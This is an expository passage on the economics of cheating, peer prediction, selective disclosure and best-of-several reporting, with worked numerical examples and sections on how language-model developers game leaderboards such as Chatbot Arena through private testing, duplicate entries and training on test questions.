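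Wu and Bayer tested a contest in which theory predicts that identical players will sometimes behave differently. Two teams, each with a contestant and a manager, divide a prize of 90 points. A team's share is its contestant's effort divided by the total effort, and cheating makes effort count double. The contestant keeps two thirds of the team's points but bears the whole cost of effort. Both team members say whether they want to cheat, and a random draw decides whose wish counts. The contestants see whether each team is cheating before they choose their effort.

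The other team's choice affects the value of cheating only through effort. Cheating brings a contestant 10 more points of prize money either way. But if only one team cheats, the contest is lopsided, and both contestants have reason to spend 13.3 points on effort instead of 15. A contestant who cheats alone therefore saves 1.7 points, while one who cheats to match a rival spends 1.7 more. This makes cheating worth 11.7 points to a contestant if the other team is honest and 8.3 if it isn't. Effort isn't deducted from managers' payoffs, so cheating is worth 5 points to them in both cases.

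An audit catches a cheating team a quarter of the time, and the fine is 65 or 55 points. If contestants pay the whole fine, their expected fine for cheating is about 16 or 14 points, so they should never cheat, while managers pay nothing and should always cheat. If managers pay a third of the fine, the contestant's expected share falls to 10.8 or 9.2. Both figures lie between 8.3 and 11.7, so either one contestant wants to cheat and the other doesn't, or both randomise. The managers' expected share is 5.4 or 4.6, and only 5.4 is enough to deter them. Sharing the fine should therefore reduce cheating when the fine is 65 points and increase it when the fine is 55.

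The experiment involved 248 people in Adelaide, who played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. The table compares the share who chose to cheat with the prediction.

| | Contestants: predicted | Contestants: actual | Managers: predicted | Managers: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fine, contestant pays | 0% | 42% | 100% | 80% |
| High fine, shared | 50% | 50% | 0% | 56% |
| Low fine, contestant pays | 0% | 45% | 100% | 80% |
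| Low fine, shared | 50% | 62% | 100% | 62% |

People responded to incentives, but much less than the theory predicts. Contestants cheated more when they paid less of the fine, and managers cheated less when they paid some of it. Sharing the high fine reduced overall cheating from 61 to 53 percent. In the last ten rounds the estimated reduction was about 11 percentage points, which is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.073). Sharing the low fine made no difference. Wu and Bayer then tried a fine of 40. Theory predicts that sharing this fine raises cheating from 50 to 100 percent, but cheating rose only from 58 to 63 percent.

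The one exact match in the table is weak support for the predicted equilibria. An average of 50 percent could come from contestants who each cheated half the time, or from pairs in which one always cheated and the other never did. The theory also predicted that managers would not cheat at all, but they cheated more often than the contestants. The same four people met 20 times, so they had chances to retaliate, which the theory leaves out.

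Cheating didn't reduce effort here either. Contestants spent between 16.5 and 18.9 points on average under the four rules, more than the predicted 13.3 to 15. The excess was about 2 points larger when both teams cheated than when neither did, although in theory effort should be the same in both cases. Wu and Bayer also repeatedly saw contestants respond to a rival's very high effort by raising their own, when they would have earned more by cutting back.

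## Recorders who must work to read the signal and are paid for agreeing

Reading a signal often takes effort. In most of the models so far it took none, and people chose only what to write down. A teacher who skims an essay may misread it, and one who reads it closely may still miscode it if there is a reward for doing so. An evaluator who wants accurate marks has to discourage both skimming and miscoding, and she usually has no answer key for essays.

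One solution is to give the same essay to two people and pay each of them if their marks match. Peer prediction schemes like this reward people by comparing their reports with those of their peers. The simplest version, output agreement, takes its name from work on the ESP game, which rewarded players for giving an image the same label.

### Two readers and one essay

Suppose half of all essays are good. A recorder who reads an essay carefully judges it correctly 80 percent of the time, and one who doesn't is right half the time. Recorders dislike the effort of careful reading as much as losing €1, and each gets €10 if their marks match.

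If both read carefully and write what they think, they are both right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent of the time. Their marks therefore match 68 percent of the time, and each nets 6.80 − 1 = €5.80. A recorder who stops reading while her colleague carries on will match only half the time and get €5. Careful, honest work is therefore an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one:

| What a recorder nets | Colleague reads and is honest | Colleague always writes "good" |
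|---|---|---|
| Reads and is honest | €5.80 | €4 |
| Always writes "good" | €5 | €10 |

If both recorders always write "good", each gets €10 without reading anything, and neither wants to change. The evaluator then learns nothing from the marks, and the recorders earn far more than they would for honest work.

Honest work also stops being an equilibrium if most essays are good. If 80 percent are good, an essay that a recorder thinks is bad is equally likely to be good or bad. Writing "good" every time matches an honest colleague 68 percent of the time, as often as careful reading does, so no bonus for agreement makes reading worthwhile. If 90 percent are good, even a recorder who reads an essay carefully and thinks it is bad does better to write "good", because her colleague probably will. Paying for agreement therefore discourages recorders from reporting rare results, which may be the ones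 the evaluator most needs.

### How much effort agreement can buy

Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, studied how large the bonus should be when effort costs some people more than others. Each recorder privately learns her effort cost for a task and then decides whether to work. Working makes her more likely to be right, which helps her if her colleague is right and hurts her if her colleague is wrong. It therefore adds

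bonus × (accuracy with effort − accuracy without) × (2*a* − 1)

to her expected pay, where *a* is the chance that her colleague's mark is right. In the example this is 10 × 0.3 × 0.6 = €1.80. A recorder works if her effort cost is below this amount, and in a symmetric equilibrium everyone uses the same threshold.

The threshold depends on how many others work. Suppose idle recorders are right 60 percent of the time instead of 50. Effort costs range from 0 to €2, and their frequency falls linearly to zero at €2, so three quarters of recorders have a cost below €1. With a bonus of €10, the threshold is €1. The three quarters who work are right 80 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, so *a* is 0.75 and working adds 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = €1 to the expected bonus.

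If the evaluator halves the bonus, the share of recorders who work falls from 75 to 29 percent. Effort falls by more than half because each recorder who stops reading the signal gives the others less reason to read it. A bonus of about €16.70 would make everyone work.

Liu and Chen also found that comparing each mark with the majority of a recorder's colleagues costs less than comparing it with one colleague's, at least in a large enough group. In the first example, the smallest bonus that makes a recorder read carefully is about €5.60 if she must match one careful colleague and €4.20 if she must match the majority of three. The majority is right about 90 percent of the time, so paying her to match it rewards accuracy more reliably.

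### Reversed reports

Recorders in Liu and Chen's model can report what they read or reverse it. Every equilibrium with honest reports has a mirrored one in which recorders work just as hard but write "bad" for essays they think are good and "good" for essays they think are bad. Two reversed marks match as often as two honest ones, so the recorders earn the same, but the evaluator gets most essays wrong.

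Liu and Chen suggest a remedy for an evaluator who knows that more than half of the essays are good. She can occasionally compare a mark with a random draw that comes up "good" at the known rate. If 60 percent of essays are good, honest marks match the draw 51 percent of the time and reversed marks 49 percent. But a recorder who writes "good" without reading matches it 60 percent of the time, so the evaluator can't use the draw very often.

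Liu and Chen prove that if idle recorders are right more than half the time, there is no equilibrium in which careful recorders report what they read and idle ones report something else. A recorder's best report depends on whether her colleagues' marks are usually right. If they are, she earns more by reporting honestly whether or not she worked, because her own reading is probably right either way. If they are usually wrong, she earns more by reversing her reading, again whether or not she worked. If they are right exactly half the time, working adds nothing to her pay, so nobody works.

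The proof doesn't cover recorders who ignore what they read and all write "good". Liu and Chen acknowledge that their scheme doesn't prevent this collusion and that recorders earn more by it. If idle recorders are right only half the time, as in the first example, there is also an equilibrium without collusion in which nobody works, although recorders earn less in it than in an equilibrium with honest work.

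### Jurors who vote against their own judgment

In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022) analysed settling disputes by paying jurors for agreeing with each other. Kleros, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, appoints ordinary users as jurors and pays more to those who vote with the majority. It had reportedly settled more than a thousand disputes by the time of the paper.

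Jurors in the model choose how much effort to make. In a typical case, a juror who makes no effort is right half the time, and each further unit of effort improves her accuracy by less than the last:

accuracy = 1 − ½*e*^(−effort).

If a juror expects a correct vote to pay 4 more than a wrong one, she makes about 0.7 units of effort and is right 75 percent of the time. If the difference is 2 or less, she makes no effort. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that, whatever the payment rule, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort, because the other votes are then coin tosses and studying the case doesn't help a juror match them. Every equilibrium here also has a counterpart in which all the jurors reverse their votes.

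Some jurors in the model are misinformed, meaning that studying a case makes them more likely to be wrong. Jurors don't know whether they are misinformed, but they can compare their own opinions on past cases with the verdicts. A juror who finds that she usually disagreed with the majority does best to study the new case and then vote against her own conclusion. If the majority is usually right, this deliberate miscoding offsets her misreading of the case, and her vote is more likely to be correct than a sincere one. In the mirrored equilibrium, the misinformed jurors vote sincerely, the well-informed ones vote against their own judgment, and the verdict is usually wrong.

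### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

An evaluator needs to look at several essays to tell blind agreement from real agreement, because recorders who always write "good" also give matching marks to unrelated essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) built a scheme on this idea in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, describe a version in which a recorder earns the bonus if her mark matches her colleague's on the same essay, but loses the same amount if it matches her colleague's mark on an essay she didn't grade.

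In the first example, two honest recorders' marks match 68 percent of the time on the same essay and 50 percent of the time on different essays, so each recorder nets 10 × (0.68 − 0.50) − 1 = €0.80. Two recorders who always write "good" match every time on both the same and different essays, so they get nothing. When 80 percent of essays are good, paying for simple agreement gave recorders no reason to read. With the match rate on different essays subtracted, an honest recorder still nets about €0.15 in that case, and one who writes "good" without reading gets nothing.

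### Agreement on the wrong thing

This reply works only if recorders have nothing else to agree on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that a student grading other students' essays can see their length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. Suppose half of the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and both recorders write "good" for the long essays and "bad" for the short ones. Their marks always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones. Each therefore earns 10 × (1 − 0.5) = €5 without reading, instead of €0.80 for honest work.

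Gao and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know in advance how recorders' readings are distributed, no payment scheme based only on their reports can stop them in every setting from reporting an easily seen feature instead of quality. Suppose the feature varies across essays, and matches between recorders, in exactly the same pattern as careful judgments of quality. The evaluator sees the same pattern of marks whichever one the recorders report, so she has to pay them the same. The recorders are better off reporting the feature because it saves them the effort of reading.

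Recorders can prefer the feature that takes less effort to read even if the pattern isn't identical in practice, as the example shows. But they also have to settle on the same feature without discussing it, and the proof doesn't establish how often they would. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on peer prediction as mixed. In some studies people reported truthfully, and in another they settled on uninformative answers.

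Their own solution is to have a trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, grade some of the essays. Suppose her grades are always right and recorders don't know which essays she will grade. The evaluator pays €10 for a mark that matches hers and a flat amount for each essay she doesn't grade. On an essay she grades, careful reading raises a recorder's chance of a match from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth €3. If she grades one essay in three, careful reading raises the recorder's expected pay by €1 per essay, which is enough to cover the €1 that reading costs the recorder.

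The evaluator would need more checks if she also paid for agreement on the unchecked essays, because the checks would have to outweigh what the recorders earn by agreeing with each other. She would have to check about 68 percent of essays before honest work paid both recorders more than agreeing on length, whether or not she subtracted chance agreement. With a flat payment for unchecked essays, a recorder can earn more only by matching the trusted grade, and careful work is the best choice whatever the other recorder does.

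Gao and colleagues prove that a flat payment needs no more checks than any peer-prediction scheme they knew of that doesn't require prior knowledge of the readings. The proof relies on some further assumptions about the feature that takes little effort to observe and about how the evaluator scores reports. They count only the checks, not the rewards, which makes sense if students earn grades or points but less sense if the evaluator pays in cash.

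### Where to draw the line between good and bad

A recorder in these models reads an essay as simply good or bad, whereas real readers form a finer impression and then have to choose a cutoff between the two. Frongillo and colleagues show that paying recorders for agreement can shift that cutoff, even if everyone has read the essays and there is no easily observed feature for the recorders to agree on.

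In their example, each recorder's impression is the sum of a part that all recorders share and a part that is hers alone. Both parts are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the evaluator announces that essays above 0.1 are good. A recorder whose impression is 0.11 should write "good". But she knows that some of her impression is hers alone, so she expects her colleague's to be only about 0.055. She gives her colleague a 48 percent chance of being above 0.1, so she writes "bad".

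Other recorders just above the line do the same, which in effect raises the pass mark to, say, 0.13, and "bad" becomes the better answer for recorders just above that. The pass mark keeps rising until everyone writes "bad" for every essay. If it starts below 0, it falls until everyone writes "good". A pass mark of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small error sets off the same drift. In a model with only two readings, a pass mark of 0.1 would have seemed safe, because a recorder who knew only that her impression was above 0.1 would think there was a 64 percent chance that her colleague's was too.

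Subtracting chance agreement reverses the drift. With a pass mark of 0.1, only 47 percent of marks are good. A recorder whose impression is 0.09 thinks there is a 48 percent chance that her colleague will write "good", which is slightly above the 47 percent expected by chance, so she writes "good" too. The pass mark then falls towards 0 and stays there. The marks remain informative, but half of the essays pass regardless of the standard the evaluator announced. Frongillo and colleagues found that two more elaborate schemes don't avoid the problem either. Their recorders get their impressions without effort, so the model shows how paying for agreement leads to miscoding but not how a moving pass mark affects the incentive to read.

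### Colleagues who rate each other

In a team, the people who rate their colleagues' work also help to produce the result. *Relational Contracts with Subjective Peer Evaluations* (Deb, Li and Mukherjee, 2016) studies a firm that bases pay on public measures of performance and on workers' private reports about each other. The firm can get fully efficient effort even with a one-off contract if different people do the work and the rating. When each worker does both, the firm can't separate the incentive to work from the incentive to report truthfully, and the best one-off contract is inefficient.

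This example shows one way the two incentives can interact. Suppose two teachers share a class, which has an 80 percent chance of doing well if both work and a 40 percent chance if one idles. Each sees whether the other is working and rates her as good or bad. To encourage accurate ratings, the school pays a teacher €500 if her rating of her colleague matches the class's result.

If both work, an honest teacher expects €400 from this payment. If she idles and still rates her hard-working colleague as good, she expects €200. But if she idles and rates her colleague as bad, she expects €300, because the class will probably do badly. Lying halves her loss from idling, from €200 to €100. If effort costs her €150, she will idle and rate her colleague as bad. An outside observer who only rates the teachers can't do this, because she can't affect the class's result.

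### Reputation instead of agreement

An evaluator may not need to pay for agreement if recorders want others to think they are able. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel of experts who each receive a piece of evidence on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chemical is safe. Each expert also has a tie, perhaps to a company, that favours one of the answers. Reading the evidence takes no effort, but reporting against her tie has a private cost. Unlike the misreporting cost *k*, which applied to lying, this cost can fall on an honest report. The truth comes out later, and the public then judges each expert's ability from her report. The experts don't know their own ability.

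Let *x* be the share of experts who follow the evidence when it conflicts with their tie. The reputation they gain by doing so depends on the *x* the public expects, and in equilibrium that expectation is correct. There is always a pooling equilibrium, in which *x* is zero and every expert reports what her tie favours.

An auditor knows the experts' ties and decides in advance what she will publish about them once the reports are in. She can keep the ties secret, name each expert's tie, or publish only the number of experts with ties in each direction. Suppose experts read the evidence correctly 60 percent of the time on average, and let *x* be the share of experts who follow the evidence. Suppose also that, under secrecy, when the public expects *x* to be very low, the share who find it worthwhile to follow the evidence is only 0.9 times the expected share. The public would then have to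 keep lowering its expectation, and *x* would fall to zero.

Naming the ties reduces this multiple to 0.225. The public gives less weight to a report that fits the expert's tie, but it also excuses her for making it, since even an able expert might have done the same. Publishing only the number of ties on each side raises the multiple, to almost 1.125 in very large panels. The public can't excuse any particular expert, and because it knows the count, an unexpected report changes its view of who has which tie. If the multiple is above 1, *x* rises from near zero until it levels off.

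With these numbers, every panel of 18 or more experts has a symmetric equilibrium in which some experts follow evidence against their tie and others don't. Complete honesty is not an equilibrium, because even if the public expected all experts to follow the evidence, only 94 percent of those with evidence against their tie would find it worthwhile. Pooling remains an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If a tiny share of experts always followed the evidence, the panel would move away from pooling under the count but stay near it under secrecy or naming. Near pooling, the count gives weaker incentives than secrecy in panels of fewer than ten. With a single expert, the count is the same as naming her tie.

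Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for any given *x*, an observer learns as much about the question from the count of experts with ties to each side as from the full list of names. For example, if 30 of 50 experts have ties that favour "safe" and 33 report "safe", the three extra reports are evidence that the chemical is safe, whoever made them.

If the truth never comes out, the public can judge an expert only by comparing her report with those of her colleagues, as in peer prediction. If *x* is also close to zero, secrecy and naming give experts almost no reason to follow the evidence. In a large panel, the count still provides about three quarters of the incentive that secrecy provides when the truth does come out. Lukyanov and Salakhov establish this only for small departures from pooling, and they don't show that an equilibrium with informative reports exists in this case.

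## Reporting only the good results

Many agents, unlike the experts on a panel, can choose not to report a result they dislike. A teacher who withholds a bad score leaves no false entry for an inspector to find, so a penalty for lying hardly deters her. But unlike a teacher who miscodes, she can't show a good score unless she has one. The damage to effort depends on how the evaluator interprets a missing score.

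### When silence is bad news

Suppose class scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the ministry knows that every teacher has a score. A teacher can show her score or keep quiet, but she can't alter it, and she wants the ministry to think her class did as well as possible. If nobody showed a score, the ministry would assume that a silent teacher had the average, 50. Every teacher above 50 would then do better to show her score. The remaining silent teachers would average 25, so those above 25 would show their scores too. This continues until only a teacher with a 0 has nothing to gain by showing her score. Economists call this unravelling, and *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2017) traces the argument to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

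Unravelling stops early if the ministry doesn't know whether a teacher has a score. Ben-Porath and colleagues take this version of the model from Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). Suppose a random half of classes sit the test, and only their teachers know which. A silent teacher may then have no score or be hiding a bad one. In equilibrium the ministry treats silence as a score of about 41, and teachers with higher scores show them. Half of all teachers have no score, and their classes would average 50. Another 21 percent are hiding scores that average 21. Together these groups average 41, so the ministry judges silent teachers correctly on average. This is still unfair to the untested teachers, who look worse than they are because the ministry can't tell them apart from those hiding bad scores. If 90 percent of classes sat the test, the ministry would treat silence as a score of 24.

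### What withholding does to effort

The earlier teacher example, with *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4 and an effort cost of 2, shows how this affects effort. Suppose again that the evaluator pays 10 times the probability that the signal is good, and that a result exists 60 percent of the time whether or not the teacher works.

If she must show any result she has, a good one earns her 10 more than a bad one. Working adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.4 to her expected pay, which is enough for her to work. If she may hide a bad result, she earns about 6.2 by staying silent, as long as the evaluator expects her to work. A good result then earns her only 3.8 more than a bad one, so working adds only 0.9 and she stops. Once the evaluator expects her to be idle, she earns 2.1 by staying silent. Working would then add 1.9, which is still too little for her to start again.

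If a result exists 90 percent of the time, an agent who reports nothing receives 2.9, and working adds 2.6. She works even though she is free to hide bad results. Free miscoding is worse because it would leave her with no reason to work, however sure the evaluator was that a result existed.

### Hiding failures makes gambles attractive

Withholding results can also change which work an agent takes on. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example with two projects. One yields 4 for certain, and the other yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. An observer can't see which project the agent chose, and he cares only about what she believes the outcome to be. Suppose he has a 40 percent chance of obtaining proof of the outcome before it becomes public, and can show or hide that proof.

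If the observer expects the safe project, she takes silence to mean a 4. An agent who secretly gambled could then show a 6 whenever he had proof of one and otherwise keep quiet, which would give him 4.4 on average, so he won't stick to the safe project. If she expects the gamble, she takes silence to mean 2.25. Switching to the safe project would then give him 2.95 on average, slightly less than the 3 he gets from the gamble. He therefore averages 3, although he would have chosen the safe project and received 4 if he had no control over what she learned.

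Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the agent's payoff is at least half of what the best project would give him, if outcomes can't be negative and he has some chance of obtaining proof. Long shots bring him closest to this minimum. Suppose he can have 1.8 for certain or a one-in-ten chance of 10, and he obtains proof one time in ten. There is an equilibrium in which he chooses the long shot, even though it is worth only 1 on average. The guarantee improves if he also cares about the true outcome. If he gives it a weight of α and the observer's belief a weight of 1 − α, he gets at least (1 + √α)/2 of the best payoff, which is 75 percent when α is 0.25. There is no such guarantee if projects can produce unlimited losses.

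An opponent who can reveal the agent's failures pushes him toward safer choices. A politician whose challenger is more likely than he is to have proof of how a policy turned out will choose policies that are too safe. If both are equally likely to have proof, he chooses the best policy. All projects in this model take the same amount of work, so the model covers where the agent directs his effort, not how much he exerts.

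### Competition to be chosen

An evaluator who chooses between several selective reporters also loses only a limited amount. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) studies candidates who each commit to a rule for what they will reveal, much as the start-ups committed to an auditor. Suppose the evaluator picks one of ten candidates, each with a 10 percent chance of being good. If all were honest, she would get a good candidate 65 percent of the time. But a candidate who revealed nothing while the others were honest would raise its chance of being picked from 10 to 39 percent, because it would win whenever the other nine were bad. In equilibrium all ten use the same partly revealing rule, and the evaluator gets a good candidate about 53 percent of the time.

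Banerjee and colleagues prove that full honesty would never give the evaluator more than about 22 times what she gets in equilibrium, even when the candidates differ. They also show that it can give her about twice as much, so the worst case is somewhere between about 2 and 22 times. In their model, the candidates don't choose how good to be.

### The best of several tries

An agent can also produce extra results to choose among them. Suppose a class sits a test several times and the teacher reports only its best score. Each score is the class's true level plus normally distributed luck. The table shows how far the best score exceeds the true level on average, in standard deviations of luck.

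| Number of tries | Average gain | Added by the last try |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.01 |

The first few extra tries raise the best score a lot, and later ones hardly raise it at all. Suppose the teacher has time for 20 tries, and each try she gives up for teaching raises the class's true level by 0.1 standard deviations. If she is allowed only one try, she teaches the rest of the time and raises the level by 1.9. If she may report the best score, she keeps testing as long as another try adds more than 0.1, so she tests six times. She raises the true level by only 1.4 but reports an average gain of 2.67. If luck varied twice as much, she would test ten times and raise the true level by 1.0.

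When a teacher needs only one good mark to earn a bonus, each extra try reduces her gain from working. She fails all *n* tries with probability 0.2ⁿ if she works and 0.6ⁿ if she shirks. With a bonus of 10, working adds 4 to her expected pay if she has one try, 3.2 with two, 2.1 with three and 1.3 with four. Since her effort costs 2, she works if she gets up to three free tries and shirks if she gets four.

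Now let her try as often as she likes, at a cost of *t* per try. If *t* is below 4, she keeps trying until she passes, whether or not she worked. That takes 1/*p* = 1.25 tries on average if she worked and 1/*q* = 2.5 if she didn't, so she works if

*t* × (1/*q* − 1/*p*) ≥ *c*.

Here *t* must be at least 1.6. The bonus doesn't appear in the condition, just as it didn't matter to a teacher who was sure she could miscode. A ministry that wants more teaching should make retakes more expensive.

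An evaluator who knows that everyone reports the best of ten tries can subtract 1.54 standard deviations from each score. The corrected score is a better measure than a single try, because the standard deviation of the luck in the best of ten is only about 0.59 times that in a single try. As with uneven inflation, the problem arises when she doesn't know how many tries each agent made.

In machine learning, researchers are supposed to choose a model's settings on one set of data and keep a separate test set for the final score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared eight model designs, first with settings chosen properly and then with settings chosen by their score on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised all the scores by nearly the same amount. The same design came first either way, and on two of the datasets the whole ranking was identical. But all the designs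 went through the same selection, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one competitor makes many more attempts than another.

### Publishing the study that worked

The same arithmetic can model selective publication in research. Suppose half of the hypotheses that researchers test are true. A study finds an effect 80 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5 percent of the time if it is false. If each researcher runs one study and publishes only a positive finding, 94 percent of published findings are true. If each researcher can run up to ten studies and publish the first positive one, they publish findings for almost all the true hypotheses and 40 percent of the false ones, so only 71 percent of published findings are true.

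The condition for unlimited retakes shows when this discourages careful thought. Suppose a careful researcher always picks a true hypothesis and a careless one always picks a false one. The careless researcher needs 20 studies on average to get a positive finding and the careful one needs 1.25, so care is worthwhile if it takes less time than about 19 studies. Almost any amount of thought is worthwhile if each study is a month-long experiment, but a day of thought is too much if each is a one-minute reanalysis of old data.

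### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Companies that develop language models also choose between improving a model and testing another version. Many of them compete on the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks models by a score based on these votes. Providers could see the scores of their unreleased models and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million comparisons from the site, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample they collected between January and March 2025, they found 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

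*The Leaderboard Illusion* used a simulation to estimate the benefit of testing several variants and reporting only the best result. It gives two figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the true benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

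According to the table of tries, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, whereas a gain of 11 from 50 tests requires one of about 5. Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of roughly 20 points and four other models in between. If those are 95 percent margins, the standard deviation from luck is about 10 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical models would gain about 20. Luck alone is therefore very unlikely to add 100 points, but it could add more than 11 when a model has few votes. LMArena correctly objects that the scores don't really differ because their margins overlap, but somebody who looks only at the ranking sees one copy of the model five places above the other.

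Variants of a model usually differ, so choosing the one with the best score is partly useful. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Suppose the true levels of a provider's variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten scores would then be about 34 points above average, and about 28 of those points would reflect a higher true level. LMArena similarly argues that testing helps providers find their best models.

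"Real" here means only that Arena's users prefer the answers. Willison (2025) quotes the site as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Private tests also give a provider users' questions, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the site's data from zero to 70 percent of a model's training mixture raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to the site itself.

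The two sides also disagree about who could run private tests. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured providers knew they could test many variants, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. This matters because private testing distorts a ranking most when some providers do much more of it than others. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its product.

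Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of unreleased variants. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, doesn't do this (Arena, 2026). Providers may still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. But the score of a model tested before its release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Choosing the best-scoring variant doesn't inflate the new votes, but the old ones may still count. If they do, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point advantage to about 7. Providers also can't stop the test of a model that is already public, so they can't withdraw one that starts badly.

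### Entering the same model twice

A provider can get several tries without private tests by releasing near-copies of a model and hoping that one does well. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each copy to a lottery ticket, since it collects its own votes. A copy is also a new competitor and can lower or raise the original's score, but they prove that this effect is small when there are many votes. Copying is useful if the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first in some ranking that the provider cares about. Such chances are common on Arena because the models are closely matched. At the time of the paper, users preferred the top model to the one in twentieth place only 58 percent of the time.

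As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose asking each provider to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models concerned all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a provider enters two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1069 and B 1052, both keep their scores. If A scores 1052 and B 1069, both get 1052. A always ends up with its own score and B can never overtake it, so the provider gains nothing by entering the second copy. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough votes, a provider can gain very little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. The rule can't deal with private testing, however, because a provider that submits only the model that did best in its tests has no copies to rank.

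### When developers compete on the same test

Competition between developers can also encourage real improvement. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers who invest in skills such as mathematics and coding and cannot fake results. Each developer wants to win as many comparisons as possible relative to what it invests. They prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough compared with how sharply users distinguish between language models. If the developers are identical, one such equilibrium is symmetric.

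For example, suppose two developers each turn an investment of *x* into a skill of log(1 + *x*), and a developer whose skill exceeds its rival's by *z* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Winning is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs 0.05. In the symmetric equilibrium both invest 4 units, so each spends 0.2 and has an even chance of winning.

If skill instead rises in proportion to investment and users notice small differences, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. Two developers at the same level would each want to invest slightly more, and one that had fallen far behind would want to overtake the other. The rank-order tournaments with too little luck had a similar problem.

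Raman and colleagues also found that scores on Arena have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the twentieth fell by 61 percent. They don't claim that the leaderboard caused this. But smaller gaps make another try more valuable, because a lucky gain of the same size now moves a model past more rivals.

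Developers can also raise a score by training on the test questions. An appendix to *Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a group of French and English language models, treats this as a game between developers. A developer gains by doing more of it than the average developer, but loses some of its model's general ability and risks detection. Its best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, because their choices affect only the average it is compared with. If training on the questions harms general ability more than it helps the relative score, nobody does it, no matter how poor detection is. Under other conditions, the only equilibrium is for every developer to do it to the same extent, so none gains an advantage and all lose some general ability and risk detection.

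Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but a developer that knows which tasks the test covers can still neglect all others. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks*, prove that a fixed, published list of tasks can't guarantee the best result for society if the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters. They propose that the evaluator secretly draw a task at random. The developer then prepares for whatever it thinks might come up, possibly including tasks the evaluator hasn't thought of. If the developer's expectations match what society needs, the developer's best choice is also best for society.

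Each round of testing teaches the developer more about what the evaluator tends to ask. In a version of their model where the developer starts with correct expectations about what society needs, Truong and colleagues derive a limit on how much society can lose from this learning. The limit rises with every task revealed, and it guarantees nothing once the number of tasks the developer has seen reaches a third of the number that exist. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten in each round, that takes about 33 rounds. The evaluator can reveal less by using fewer tasks per round, but scores then depend more on luck. Truong and colleagues conclude that she has to keep adding new kinds of task.

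*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates developers, customers, funders and regulators responding to test scores over 40 monthly rounds. Switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to investigate, not a forecast. They assume that a published score never falls, because developers report their best result so far. Luck alone would therefore raise the published score of a developer that never improved by about 2.2 standard deviations of the noise over 40 rounds, even on a private test.

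## What audits, schools and firms show about misrecording and effort

Simulated developers respond to rewards as their programmers decided, so they can't show whether real people work less when records are easy to falsify. To test that, researchers need both the recorded and the true figures for the same work, and something that makes misrecording harder for only some people. A field experiment in India met both requirements.

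### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

In Gujarat, India, industrial plants that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The plant is the agent, its effort is whatever it does to keep its emissions down, and the auditor records the signal. Because plants choose and pay their own auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win business.

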